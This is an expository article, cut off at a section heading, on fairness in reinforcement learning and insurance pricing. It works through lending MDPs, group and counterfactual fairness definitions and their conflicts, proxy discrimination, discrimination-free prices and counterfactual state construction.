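# Specifying fairness constraints in reinforcement learning state spaces and reward functions

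## Sequential decisions and what fairness can require of them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from experience which actions bring the most reward over time. Researchers have tried such agents on decisions about people, such as whom to invite to a job interview, which patient should get a counsellor's call, and which card payment to stop and check. Fair reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep such decisions from discriminating on a protected attribute, such as race or sex. It takes most of its definitions from work on one-shot prediction, where a model scores each person once and no later decisions follow. The example of a lender who decides on loan applications every month shows which parts of that work carry over to sequential decisions.

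### The lender's problem

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP), made of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, describe lending in this form. The state s holds an applicant's features x, such as payment history, together with the protected attribute z. The action a is 1 for approval and 0 for denial. Each applicant also has an outcome y, equal to 1 for someone able to repay, and the lender's reward is

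R(y, a) = a(y − c),

where c is the cost of making the loan. If c is 0.8, a repaid loan earns 0.2, a default loses 0.8 and a denial earns nothing. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action: a borrower who repays will probably come back with a better record. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward k months away enters the total multiplied by γ to the power k. That discounted total is the return.

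A policy, written π(a | s), gives each action's probability in each state. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Suppose an applicant will repay a loan with probability 0.75. Approval loses 0.05 on average this month, so a lender who considers only this month refuses. Suppose also that repayment raises the chance of repaying a second loan to 0.9, that a default ends the relationship, and that a refused applicant returns unchanged. Next month's policy is to approve anyone whose repayment probability is above 0.8. Over two months, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and an average gain of 0.10 on the second loan, Q(s, approve) = −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.0175, while Q(s, deny) = 0, so a lender who considers both months approves.

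The state is the information the model treats as sufficient for predicting what follows, and the observation is the part of it that the agent sees. For example, an employer's plan to close a factory affects whether its workers will repay their loans, but it does not appear on their loan applications. Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022) explain in *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* that when the state and the observation differ, the problem is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent has to form a belief about the state from its observations.

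### Where a fairness requirement can go

A designer settles a good deal before the agent learns anything. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, count the planning horizon, the reward and the information that reaches the agent among these choices. For fairness, one option is to change what the agent observes, for instance by deleting z so that the policy becomes π(a | x). Deleting it and changing nothing else goes by the name of unawareness. Another option is to change the reward by subtracting a penalty λ|Δ|, where Δ is the gap between two groups in, say, their approval rates, and λ sets the price of that gap in lost profit. The designer can also leave both alone and restrict the policies from which the agent may choose. Valdrighi and colleagues do this:

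maximise E[Σ R(yₜ, aₜ)] subject to |Δₜ| ≤ ω in every month t,

with ω a small tolerance. The choice matters because it decides what the lender can trade away. Under a penalty, enough profit will pay for any gap. Under a constraint no amount of profit will, and deleting z sets no limit on the gap at all. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, doubt that the people concerned can name the right trade-off in advance. Their method treats fairness as a separate objective and shows decision makers several policies to choose from.

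### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination is direct when the decision depends on the protected attribute itself, as when a lender holds women to a stricter standard than men with the same file. It is indirect when a rule that doesn't mention the attribute still puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. US employment practice has a rough test for indirect discrimination called the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026).

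Both kinds can arise in one system. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, studied a trial in which an agent allocated scarce counselling time among patients at risk of opioid misuse. With ethnicity in the state, the agent could treat two patients in equal pain differently. Without it, the agent might still send Hispanic Americans fewer live calls, because they often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons and the agent relies on patients' own reports.

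A proxy variable is a permitted variable that affects a decision partly because it carries information about the protected attribute. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which correlate slightly with being female in the United States. If a credit model used a browsing history with many such correlates, much of their effect on its decisions could come from what they reveal together about the applicant's sex. According to *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026), EU guidelines on gender and insurance allow insurers to use a true risk factor that correlates with gender, but not a feature that correlates with gender and has no effect on claims.

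An omitted variable is a real cause of the outcome that is missing from the state or from an audit, so other variables act as proxies for it. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car insurer who cannot observe aggressive driving, which causes both accidents and a taste for red cars. The insurer therefore charges more for red cars. If members of one race prefer red for reasons unrelated to how they drive, they overpay, although race has nothing to do with accidents. They overpay because aggressive driving is not measured, without anyone guessing their race.

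### Four definitions

In what follows A is the lender's decision, Z the protected attribute with values 0 and 1, and Y the outcome. Demographic parity holds when

P(A = 1 | Z = 0) = P(A = 1 | Z = 1),

that is, when the lender approves the same share of each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. A lender could select carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still pass, so long as the shares match. And where repayment rates differ, parity rules out even a lender who approves exactly the people who will repay.

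Conditional demographic parity makes the comparison only among people with the same legitimate risk factors W:

P(A = 1 | W = w, Z = 0) = P(A = 1 | W = w, Z = 1) for every w.

If W is income and existing debt, the lender must approve the same share of each group among applicants with the same income and debt. For prices, *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) states the condition as equal average premiums, while the strict form in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) requires the whole distribution of prices to be equal. Both versions depend on the choice of W. The condition is demographic parity when W is empty, but the test can miss discrimination when W includes too much. For example, *Classification* describes an employer who demands needless schooling because one group has less of it, and a comparison among equally schooled applicants would not reveal the discrimination.

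Hardt and colleagues' own proposal, equal opportunity, compares only the people who deserve the favourable decision:

P(A = 1 | Y = 1, Z = 0) = P(A = 1 | Y = 1, Z = 1).

In each group, the lender approves the same share of those who would repay. Equalised odds is stronger because it also requires equal approval rates across groups among those who would default (Y = 0).

Counterfactual fairness concerns one applicant at a time. With U for the unobserved background causes that make a person's file what it is, Kusner and colleagues require that for every decision a and every alternative value z′

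P(A_{Z←z}(U) = a | X = x, Z = z) = P(A_{Z←z′}(U) = a | X = x, Z = z).

Counterfactual fairness requires that a woman would have had the same chance of a loan had she been a man, with everything that her sex did not cause left unchanged. To check this, an analyst uses a causal model to infer the background factors U from her actual file, switches her sex Z to the other value, and recomputes first the file and then the decision. Her wages may change in the recomputed file if sex affects wages. The causal model rests on assumptions that the data alone cannot settle. Purely statistical criteria do not need such a model, but Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations with different causal structures, which people might well judge differently, can produce identical statistics.

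### Why the definitions conflict

Groups often differ in their base rate p, the share of members who would repay. In each group the approval rate follows from p and two other numbers, the share of repayers approved (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of defaulters approved (the false positive rate, FPR):

approval rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) work this through in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, using an invented bank that screens mortgage applications. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 would repay, and of 2,000 young workers, 200 would, so the base rates of repayment are 33% and 10%. The table shows three ways of screening them, with the experienced group's figure first in each cell. The last column follows from the counts in the example.

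| Screening | Share selected | Repayers selected | Defaulters selected | Repayers among the selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 43% / 34% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 54% / 21% |
| Equal selection and equal opportunity | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% | 78% / 23% |
| Everything equal | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 33% / 10% |

Under equal error rates, the young group's selection rate is 78% of the other group's, which would fail the four-fifths rule. The middle row shows that the bank can satisfy both demographic parity and equal opportunity, but it does so by selecting young defaulters two and a half times as often as defaulters in the other group. Fewer than a quarter of the young people it selects repay. A bank that learns from its own loans will therefore see a very high default rate among young borrowers the next year, partly because of how it selected them.

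The bottom row meets every condition because selection there is independent of repayment. In general, if both groups have the same TPR and FPR, equal approval rates require (p₀ − p₁)(TPR − FPR) = 0, so either the base rates are equal or TPR = FPR and the screening is no better than a lottery.

A similar result concerns calibration, which means that in each group, for example, three in ten people given a risk score of 0.3 turn out positive. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score calibrated within groups can also give equal average scores to the positives of both groups, and to the negatives of both groups, only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Meeting the conditions even approximately requires data close to one of those two cases. The dispute behind the theorem was about COMPAS, a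 tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of rearrest. Its critics pointed to unequal error rates between Black and white defendants, its defenders pointed to equal calibration, and both claims were accurate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises the later results, which show that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict when base rates differ.

Kusner and colleagues answer that the conflict between error rates and calibration may come from measuring both against the wrong outcome. If one group repays less often because employers are prejudiced, repayment itself reflects that injustice, and the lender should predict from factors that the protected attribute did not cause. This removes the conflict for anyone who accepts the causal account, but a lender that has to cover real defaults may still want to measure its predictions against repayment.

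### What changes when decisions follow one another

Unlike a one-shot prediction, a lending decision changes the population it applies to. Approving a loan this month changes the applicant's record next month, and through it the chance of repaying again. Gajane and colleagues cite findings that fairness constraints imposed on each decision in isolation can harm groups when there is such feedback. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) reports earlier work in which even a ban on direct use of the protected attribute impeded long-term fairness.

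Often there is also no true label to compare an action with. Cimpean, Jonker and colleagues point out in *A Multi-objective Framework For Fair Reinforcement Learning* that the reward can't serve as one, because it indicates how beneficial an action was rather than whether it was correct. For example, a lender earns zero from denying a loan whether or not the applicant would have repaid it. Their framework therefore adds to the MDP a feedback signal on correctness, which may be partial, sparse or late.

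A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them. Suppose each of two groups has 100 people who would repay, and the lender approves 90 of them in one group and 30 in the other. The true positive rates are 0.9 and 0.3. But everyone in the lender's records of repaid loans was approved, so the rate computed from those records is 1 in both groups. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that equal opportunity always looks perfect when measured only on approved applicants.

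Filling in the missing outcomes with a prediction helps only if its errors are balanced. For the gap in average ability to repay, they show that

measured gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀),

where r is a group's rejection rate and e the average amount by which the model overrates its rejected members. If e is 0.10 in both groups but the lender rejects 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, the distortion is 0.04, and a true shortfall of four points in group 1 shows up as no gap at all. Their remedy is to hold the measured gap and the distortion each below half of the tolerance ω, estimating the distortion from people whom earlier policies approved.

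Whether a policy is fair can also depend on the period over which it is judged. Suppose the same number of people from each of two groups apply for loans every month, and the lender approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, swapping the rates every month. The approval rates differ by 20 percentage points each month but are equal over the year. A monthly limit below 20 points would forbid this pattern, while a yearly limit would allow it. However, the monthly gap can't be measured when only one group applies that month. *FAReL*, by Cimpean and colleagues, defines each fairness measure over a history of states, actions, rewards and feedback between two chosen dates. An agent constrained by such a measure needs some record of that history in its state.

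### How the field developed

Researchers in educational testing proposed close versions of several of these criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, and computer scientists took up the subject in earnest in the 2010s. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, date the extension of this work to reinforcement learning from a 2017 paper by Jabbari and colleagues. Under the 2017 definition, the agent may choose one action with higher probability than another in a given state only if the first action has a higher long-run value under the best policy, Q*(s, a). If each action means picking one applicant, the agent may not favour anyone over an applicant who is at least as good a prospect.

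A learner that obeys the definition exactly may need exponential time to approach the best policy, and Jabbari and colleagues got a polynomial-time algorithm only by weakening the definition. The definition also does not refer to groups. Cimpean and colleagues object in *FAReL* that it would let a bank flag more payments from one continent simply because fraud is more common there.

Gajane and colleagues divide later work into research on bias against social groups and research on sharing resources evenly, for example among users of a wireless network, where no protected attribute is involved. In the first category, they describe a hiring study in which Li and colleagues ran an algorithm on 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 firm. The algorithm explored by giving some preference to applicants whose prospects it could not predict confidently. It more than doubled the share of Black and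 Hispanic applicants selected for interview and raised the expected quality of those selected. Conventional prediction models also improved quality but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

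## Why removing the protected attribute from the state does not remove its influence

Deleting the protected attribute is the simplest change a designer can make to the state, and some laws require it. European Union law, for example, forbids insurers from using a customer's sex to set prices. Actuaries have worked out in detail how sex can still affect a price after an insurer deletes it, and their argument also applies to an agent's action values.

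### How the attribute gets back into a price

Write x for the features an insurer may use, d for the protected attribute (the z of the lending model) and m(x, d) for the expected loss of a customer with features x in group d. An insurer that ignores d charges the average loss of everyone who shares the features x. That average mixes the groups in the proportions in which they occur among those people:

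unaware price(x) = Σ_d m(x, d) P(d | x).

Here P(d | x) is the probability that someone with features x belongs to group d. Any model that predicts losses well from x alone will come close to this average without anyone having to calculate P(d | x), so the price reflects a guess about d even if nobody intends it.

Suppose the expected loss is 100 in group a and 200 in group b, and neighbourhood has no effect of its own. There are two neighbourhoods of equal size, and group b makes up 80% of North and 20% of South. The unaware prices are

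North: 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180

South: 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120.

A customer who moves from South to North pays 60 more, although living in North does not make claims more likely. Members of group a who live in North pay 80 more than their expected loss. On average, group b pays 168 and group a pays 132, so deleting d still leaves a gap of 36 between the groups, down from 100.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, keep the expected losses and change only the weights:

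discrimination-free price(x) = Σ_d m(x, d) P(d).

P(d) is the group's share of all customers, so it does not depend on the features of the person asking for a quote. In effect, the insurer prices each customer once as a member of each group and averages the prices, using these shares as fixed weights. Half of all customers belong to group b, so the price is 150 in both neighbourhoods.

*Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) states that the two formulas give different prices only if the permitted features carry information about d and expected losses differ between groups among people with the same features. If North and South had the same mix of groups, or if both groups had the same losses, ignoring d would do no harm.

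### Features that are both causes and proxies

Neighbourhood is a pure proxy in this example, so the insurer could drop it. Diabetes is also more common in some ethnic groups, but it raises medical costs, so a health insurer that drops it loses a real predictor. Lindholm and colleagues want to keep such features and remove only the part of their effect that comes from using them to infer the group.

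They illustrate this with invented data on health insurance claims, where women make up 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers. The table gives claims per year of cover.

| | Women | Men | Ignoring sex | Discrimination-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

If the insurer ignores sex, smokers appear to claim 30% more often than non-smokers. Much of that difference exists because most smokers are women and women claim more often in these data. With fixed weights for each sex, the difference falls to 9%, which is the part due to smoking.

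The correction can leave the insurer collecting too little to cover its claims. The portfolio produced 112 claims, but the discrimination-free rates total only 110.77. An insurer can close the gap by choosing other fixed weights, in this case by counting women as 48.3% of customers instead of the actual 44.8%. There is no shortfall when the effects of x and d on losses are additive, as in the neighbourhood example.

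The formula also does not depend on which group has suffered in the past. If most smokers were men, men's lower claims would make the unaware price understate the risk of smoking, and the correction would then raise the price for smokers.

The formula is sometimes undefined. Suppose one of the permitted features is the customer's college, and one college admits only women. To price its graduates with fixed weights, the insurer needs the expected loss of a man who went there, but no such man exists. The insurer can either drop the feature or assume that the difference in expected loss between men and women is the same for every college, which it cannot test with the data.

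### From prices to action values

The actuarial papers deal with prices that an insurer sets once. What follows for sequential decisions is an inference from their formula and not a result that any of them reports. An agent that observes x but not d learns the average return from an action among people with features x. For a lender's decision to approve a loan, that average is

Q(x, approve) = Σ_d Q(x, d, approve) P(d | x).

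This holds if the lender's earlier decisions depended on x alone. If the loan officers who made those decisions could see d, the weights become P(d | x, approve), because an officer's approval is evidence about the applicant's group. The action values then still partly reflect the officers' discrimination, even after d is deleted from the records.

Suppose that among applicants with identical files, approval is worth 0.10 to the lender in the long run for group a and −0.05 for group b, while denial is worth nothing. With the same two neighbourhoods as before,

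Q(North, approve) = 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 0.10 = −0.02

Q(South, approve) = 0.2 × (−0.05) + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.07.

An agent that picks the action with the highest value approves everyone in South and no one in North. Here a small change in value turns approval into refusal, whereas an insurer's guess about d changes a price gradually. With fixed weights of one half, approval is worth 0.025 in both neighbourhoods, so the agent approves everyone and the lender's average gain per applicant drops from 0.035 to 0.025.

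Fixed weights do not always help the people the agent used to refuse. If approval were worth −0.20 for group b, the average would be −0.05 in both neighbourhoods, and the agent would refuse everyone. Unlike a one-off price, an action value also depends on the policy that follows the action, so a designer who changes the weights, and therefore the policy, has to recalculate the values.

### How a history sharpens the guess

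An agent that makes repeated decisions about the same person accumulates evidence about d. Bayes' rule shows how fast. The odds that a resident of North belongs to group b are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Suppose the agent then observes a second proxy, say a shopping habit, that is four times as common in group b as in group a. Its likelihood ratio is 4. If the habit is independent of neighbourhood within each group, the odds become

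4 × 4 = 16 to 1,

so the probability rises from 80% to about 94%. A third proxy of the same strength would bring it above 98%.

In the insurance example, a North resident with the shopping habit would now pay 194, close to the 200 that an insurer would charge a known member of group b. If 80% of group b and 20% of group a have the habit, the average gap between the groups rises from 36 to 53. So as the state gains features, the unaware price moves towards the price that uses d openly. Lindholm and colleagues show that, in general, the mean squared difference between the two prices equals the average variance of m(x, d) among people with the same x. This variance is zero when x reveals d.

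An agent learns nothing more about d from seeing the same address every month, but it may learn a great deal from a year of purchases, payment dates or pain reports (which differ by ethnicity in Wang and colleagues' opioid programme). Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add such history to the state for good reasons, such as coping with partial observation. An agent with a memory can then form a belief about d as readily as about anything else that affects its reward.

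### What the correction needs

An insurer can compute the unaware price without knowing anyone's group. To compute the discrimination-free price, it must estimate m(x, d), which requires knowing d for at least some of the people in its loss data, but not for the customer who asks for a quote.

*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* notes that the EU ban on pricing by gender has led many insurers to stop collecting data on gender. A rule meant to prevent discrimination can therefore leave insurers without the data they would need to remove indirect discrimination.

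One answer is to work with partial records. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices*, built a neural network that takes only the permitted features as input and produces one expected loss for each group. It also learns to predict each customer's group, so it can use customers whose group is not recorded. On synthetic data with complete records, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network. With incomplete records, it did much better than an ordinary network trained only on customers whose group was known, and its advantage grew as more of this data was missing. It also performed well when the gaps were not random, which matters because people who decline to state their ethnicity may differ from those who state it.

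Another answer is to have a trusted third party hold a version of the protected attribute d to which a privacy mechanism has added random errors. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) describes a scheme in which the insurer sends features and losses to this third party. The third party fits a separate loss function for each group and returns the prices, so the insurer never sees anyone's group.

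The errors need correcting, as the neighbourhood example shows. Suppose the mechanism records the wrong group for 10% of people, chosen at random. In North, the average loss is 197 among residents recorded as group b and 131 among those recorded as group a, because many of the latter belong to group b. Averaging these with equal weights gives 164 in North, and the same calculation gives 136 in South. Treating the noisy labels as accurate therefore leaves a gap of 28 between the neighbourhoods, compared with the original 60. A third party that knows the error rate can recover the true losses of 100 and 200, which again average to 150. Zhang and colleagues also provide an estimator for when nobody knows the error rate, with statistical guarantees for both cases.

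### Measuring how much of a price depends on the guess

An auditor who cannot replace a price may still want to know how bad it is. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, separate two quantities. Demographic unfairness (UF) is the share of the variance in prices that group averages account for:

UF = Var(E[price | d]) / Var(price).

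The proxy discrimination measure (PD) compares a price with the nearest price that involves no guess about d. They accept as free of proxy discrimination any price of the form c + Σ_d v_d m(x, d), where the constant c and the weights v_d are the same for every customer and the weights are non-negative and sum to at most 1. Then

PD = min E[(price(x) − c − Σ_d v_d m(x, d))²] / Var(price(x)),

with the minimum taken over c and the weights. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

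For the unaware prices of 180 and 120, UF is 0.36 and PD is 1. Expected losses do not vary with neighbourhood, so no acceptable price does either, and all the variation in the unaware prices comes from using neighbourhood to guess the group. In the smoking example, PD is about 0.25 because smoking itself accounts for some of the difference. An auditor can calculate PD from only the prices and an estimate of m(x, d), without seeing how the model works.

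Lindholm and colleagues applied both measures to a real motor insurance portfolio with 41,608 claims. The insurer recorded each customer's ethnicity to monitor who was buying cover but did not use it to set prices. One of the five ethnic groups had 36 claims per 100 years of cover, compared with 23 to 26 in the others. The researchers fitted their own neural network to the data and compared three prices.

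| Price | UF | PD |
|---|---|---|
| Uses ethnicity | 0.089 | 0.0092 |
| Ignores ethnicity | 0.064 | 0.0028 |
| Discrimination-free | 0.053 | 0 |

Removing ethnicity from the model left more than two thirds of the measured group disparity. Most of the remaining disparity came from differences between the groups in features, such as age and type of vehicle, that predict claims whatever the driver's ethnicity. Proxy discrimination accounted for less than half of it, since the discrimination-free price still had a UF of 0.053.

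A PD of 0.0028 means that guesses about ethnicity account for less than 0.3% of the variance in prices. This figure is an average, however, and the measure was highest for drivers aged about 20 in the group with the highest claim rate. One rating factor contributed most to the overall figure, and its most common value applied to 61% of that group and more than 80% of each of the others. *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates* (2025) addresses the same problem by sorting policyholders by their vulnerability to proxies before the insurer sets any price.

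Abootalebi and colleagues ask instead what happens to one customer's price when one feature changes a little. They split the change into a direct effect, through expected losses, and a proxy effect, through the guess about d. With two groups, the proxy effect of feature i is

∂P(b | x)/∂xᵢ × [m(x, b) − m(x, a)].

The proxy effect is zero if the feature reveals nothing about the group or if the groups have equal losses, which matches the two conditions for proxy discrimination. In the paper's analysis of a public motor insurance dataset, each extra year of age lowered the estimated odds that a driver was a woman by about 1%. At that rate, ten years of age can shift the price by at most about 2.6% of the difference between women's and men's expected costs. The paper describes the proxy effects of gender in its two case studies as weak but systematic.

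*Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing* (Miao and Pesenti, 2026) looks for the probabilities closest to the real ones under which the price is insensitive to d, meaning that a small proportional change in d would leave it unchanged. The method covers pricing rules that give extra weight to large losses and so depend on more than the expected loss. The new probabilities must also preserve the expected loss given the permitted features, a condition meant to prevent one set of customers from subsidising another. In the neighbourhood example, this condition keeps the expected losses of 180 and 120, which the discrimination-free price replaces with 150. There may be no solution for several protected attributes at once, in which case the method solves for each attribute separately and combines the results.

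### The dispute over group criteria

A price can fail the usual tests of group fairness even when it is set without inferring the protected attribute. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) proves this with a small model. A customer has two permitted features, X₁ and X₂, which are independent of each other. The protected attribute has a correlation of 0.1 with X₁ and 0.9 with X₂. The expected claim is X₁, and the variance of the claim is 1 + X₂². Given X₁ and X₂, the claim does not depend on the protected attribute. The natural price is therefore X₁, and knowing the customer's group would not change it.

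This price fails demographic parity because X₁ is correlated with the protected attribute. It also fails equalised odds, which for prices requires people with the same claims to face the same distribution of prices in every group. Claims are partly luck, so people with equal claims can still differ in X₁, and their group helps predict that difference. Finally, it fails predictive parity, which requires people who pay the same price to have the same distribution of claims in every group. The price reflects only the average claim, but the spread of claims depends on X₂, and the protected attribute is highly informative about X₂.

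In the last failure, only the spread of claims differs between groups at any given price. The average claim is the same, so an insurer or lender that cares about average losses would still find the price well calibrated.

An insurer whose customers show the correlation of 0.1 could satisfy demographic parity only by charging everyone the same, while a competitor whose customers show no such correlation could keep using X₁. Lindholm and colleagues object that the rating factors a company may use would then depend on who had bought its policies, which would distort the market.

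The later paper *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) builds this concern into a definition. A pricing rule avoids proxy discrimination if it gives a customer the same price in any two portfolios that share the same distribution of x, the same distribution of d and the same dependence of losses on both, and differ only in how x and d are associated. The unaware rule fails this test because its prices of 180 and 120 would swap if group b made up 80% of South instead of North. The discrimination-free price would stay at 150.

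They also prove that demographic parity does not guarantee the absence of proxy discrimination. In the neighbourhood example, suppose neighbourhood itself also affects losses, so that expected losses are 40 for group a and 140 for group b in North, and 100 and 200 in South. The unaware price is 120 in both places, because the high share of group b in North cancels the lower risk of living there. Everyone pays the same, so parity holds. The discrimination-free prices are 90 in North and 150 in South. Group b would then pay 102 on average and group a 138, although group b's losses are higher. Removing the guess about group membership therefore creates a disparity. The flat price of 120 scores zero under the 2026 measure, by which a price that is the same for everyone cannot discriminate by proxy. It still counts as proxy discrimination under the 2024 definition, which applies to the rule that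 produced the price.

The case for group criteria starts with outcomes. The EU directive on equal treatment, which Abootalebi and colleagues quote, defines indirect discrimination by the disadvantage that a neutral rule causes, regardless of how the rule produces it. The 2026 paper on sensitivity measures concedes that demographic parity is easy to explain and politically salient. Regulatory proposals are similarly divided. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), a 2023 draft from Colorado's insurance division would test for differences in outcomes by inferred race, whereas a proposal from the life insurers' association would test only for disparities that the model's outputs do not already contain. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* interprets New York's insurance rules as covering both outcomes and proxies.

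Another, more technical argument for group criteria is that no model can use the features to guess d if a designer transforms them until they are independent of d. *What is fair?* responds that the transformation itself has to use d. One common method takes a customer's price rank within their own group and assigns the price at that rank in a distribution common to all groups. Two customers who differ only in group can then pay different prices, which is direct discrimination.

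That objection has force where the law forbids any use of the attribute in setting an individual's price. The Gaussian model is weaker as an argument against group criteria. It shows that parity can rule out an accurate price, but people who want groups to pay the same on average have already accepted some loss of accuracy. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* makes this trade-off by treating accuracy, group fairness, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness as four goals, computing a range of compromises and selecting a balanced one. It cites Irish private health insurance, where everyone on a plan pays the same whatever their health, as a market that runs on demographic parity, but warns that low-risk customers subsidise high-risk ones.

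*Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) works out what is lost in such compromises. In its description of a tariff, the insurer sorts customers into classes, averages the expected losses within each class, and may then shift money between classes. Risk adequacy is how close each customer's premium is to their own expected loss. A separate criterion measures how much the mix of protected groups varies from class to class.

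They prove that if every customer pays exactly their own expected loss, there is a limit to how similar the classes can be in their mix of groups. Making the classes more similar than that always moves some premiums away from the risk. In the original neighbourhood example the limit is severe because expected loss depends only on the group, so exact pricing needs one class for group a and another for group b. Pricing by neighbourhood makes the classes more similar, but premiums then differ from individual expected losses by a root mean square of 40. A single class at 150 removes every difference in composition but raises that error to 50. It also charges group a an average of 50 more than its expected loss, compared with 32 more under neighbourhood pricing.

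The mix of groups across classes does not by itself determine how much risk adequacy is lost. Hansen and colleagues show that two ways of sorting customers can score the same on that criterion but give up very different amounts of risk adequacy to reach the same average premiums for the groups. The result can also depend on the population. An insurer has to cover the losses of its present customers, while a regulator may care about everyone who might apply, and a transfer that balances in one population may not balance in the other.

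## Replacing the state and reward with counterfactual versions

The actuarial correction changes how an insurer averages its predictions, whereas Wang and colleagues intervene earlier, by correcting the data an agent learns from. They replace each person's state with a list of the states the person would have had under each value of the protected attribute. The agent therefore receives the same list whichever group the person belongs to.

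### The contextual MDP

In an ordinary MDP, one set of transition probabilities and one reward function apply to everybody. A contextual MDP has a separate MDP for each value of a context variable, which here is the protected attribute Z. All of these MDPs share the same states and actions, but starting states, transitions and rewards can differ:

Sₜ = f(Z, Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Uₜ)

Rₜ = g(Z, Sₜ, Aₜ, Vₜ).

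The noise terms U and V stand for everything else that affects the state and the reward. In the opioid trial, PowerED, S is the pain a patient reports each week, A is the type of call the patient gets, and Z could be ethnicity. Ethnicity can affect the week 5 pain score directly, through how the patient reports pain, and indirectly, through the scores and calls of the first four weeks.

Write h for a patient's history so far and U(h) for the noise that an analyst infers from it. A policy is counterfactually fair if, for every history, every action a and every alternative value z′ of the attribute,

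P(A_{Z←z′}(U(h)) = a) = P(A_{Z←z}(U(h)) = a).

This extends the one-shot definition, but the comparison keeps past actions as they were. If an earlier policy gave a Hispanic patient only short calls because of her ethnicity, her non-Hispanic counterpart gets the same short calls in those weeks, and the definition covers only future decisions. Wang and colleagues hold past actions fixed because the fairness of a new policy would otherwise depend on the policy that collected the data. They also give a stricter definition that requires the same decision after any sequence of past actions. This stricter definition would require the agent to make up for earlier unfair decisions, and it lowers the best return the agent can achieve.

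### Building the new state

The method starts from records of each patient's attribute, pain scores, calls and rewards. The analyst fits a model μ(s, a, z) that predicts the average next score and reward for a patient in group z with score s who gets call a. For the first week, the analyst needs only the group averages.

Suppose the average first score is 4 among Hispanic patients and 6 among the others. A Hispanic patient who reports 5 is 1 above her group's average, so the method estimates that she would have reported 7 had she not been Hispanic. Her new state is the list (5, 7), where the score as a Hispanic patient always comes first. A non-Hispanic patient who reports 7 gets the same state.

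In later weeks the estimate is

score under z′ = observed score − μ(s, a, z) + μ(s′, a, z′),

where s is last week's observed score and s′ is last week's counterfactual score. Suppose that after a short call the model predicts 0.5s + 2 for Hispanic patients and 0.5s + 3 for the others. The Hispanic patient's predicted score is 4.5. She reports 5.5, which is again 1 above the prediction. Her counterfactual score is 0.5 × 7 + 3 + 1 = 7.5, and her new state is (5.5, 7.5). The calculation has to start from 7 because her ethnicity had already affected the score with which she entered the second week. A one-shot correction, applied to each week separately, does not follow this chain.

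The same formula gives a counterfactual reward for each group, and the analyst averages these rewards, weighted by each group's share of the population. If 20% of patients are Hispanic, and a patient's counterfactual reward is 5 if Hispanic and 4 if not, the new reward is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2. The discrimination-free price uses the same kind of fixed weights.

An ordinary offline algorithm, which learns from recorded decisions without making new ones, can then learn a policy from the new states and rewards. Wang and colleagues use fitted Q iteration, which estimates action values by a series of regressions. Each regression predicts the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, as estimated by the previous regression.

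If the counterfactual scores are exact, every policy that uses only these lists is counterfactually fair. Switching the patient's ethnicity, with the noise held fixed, changes which entry is the observed one but not the list, so the probabilities of the actions stay the same. Even a policy that uses only the first entry is fair. This argument doesn't depend on the rewards, so an agent trained on the observed rewards would also be fair. Wang and colleagues prove that, with the population weights, maximising the new return is the same as maximising the average original return in that population. They also prove that if the environment's rules do not change over time, the best fair policy of this kind needs only the latest list.

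### Matching percentiles instead of residuals

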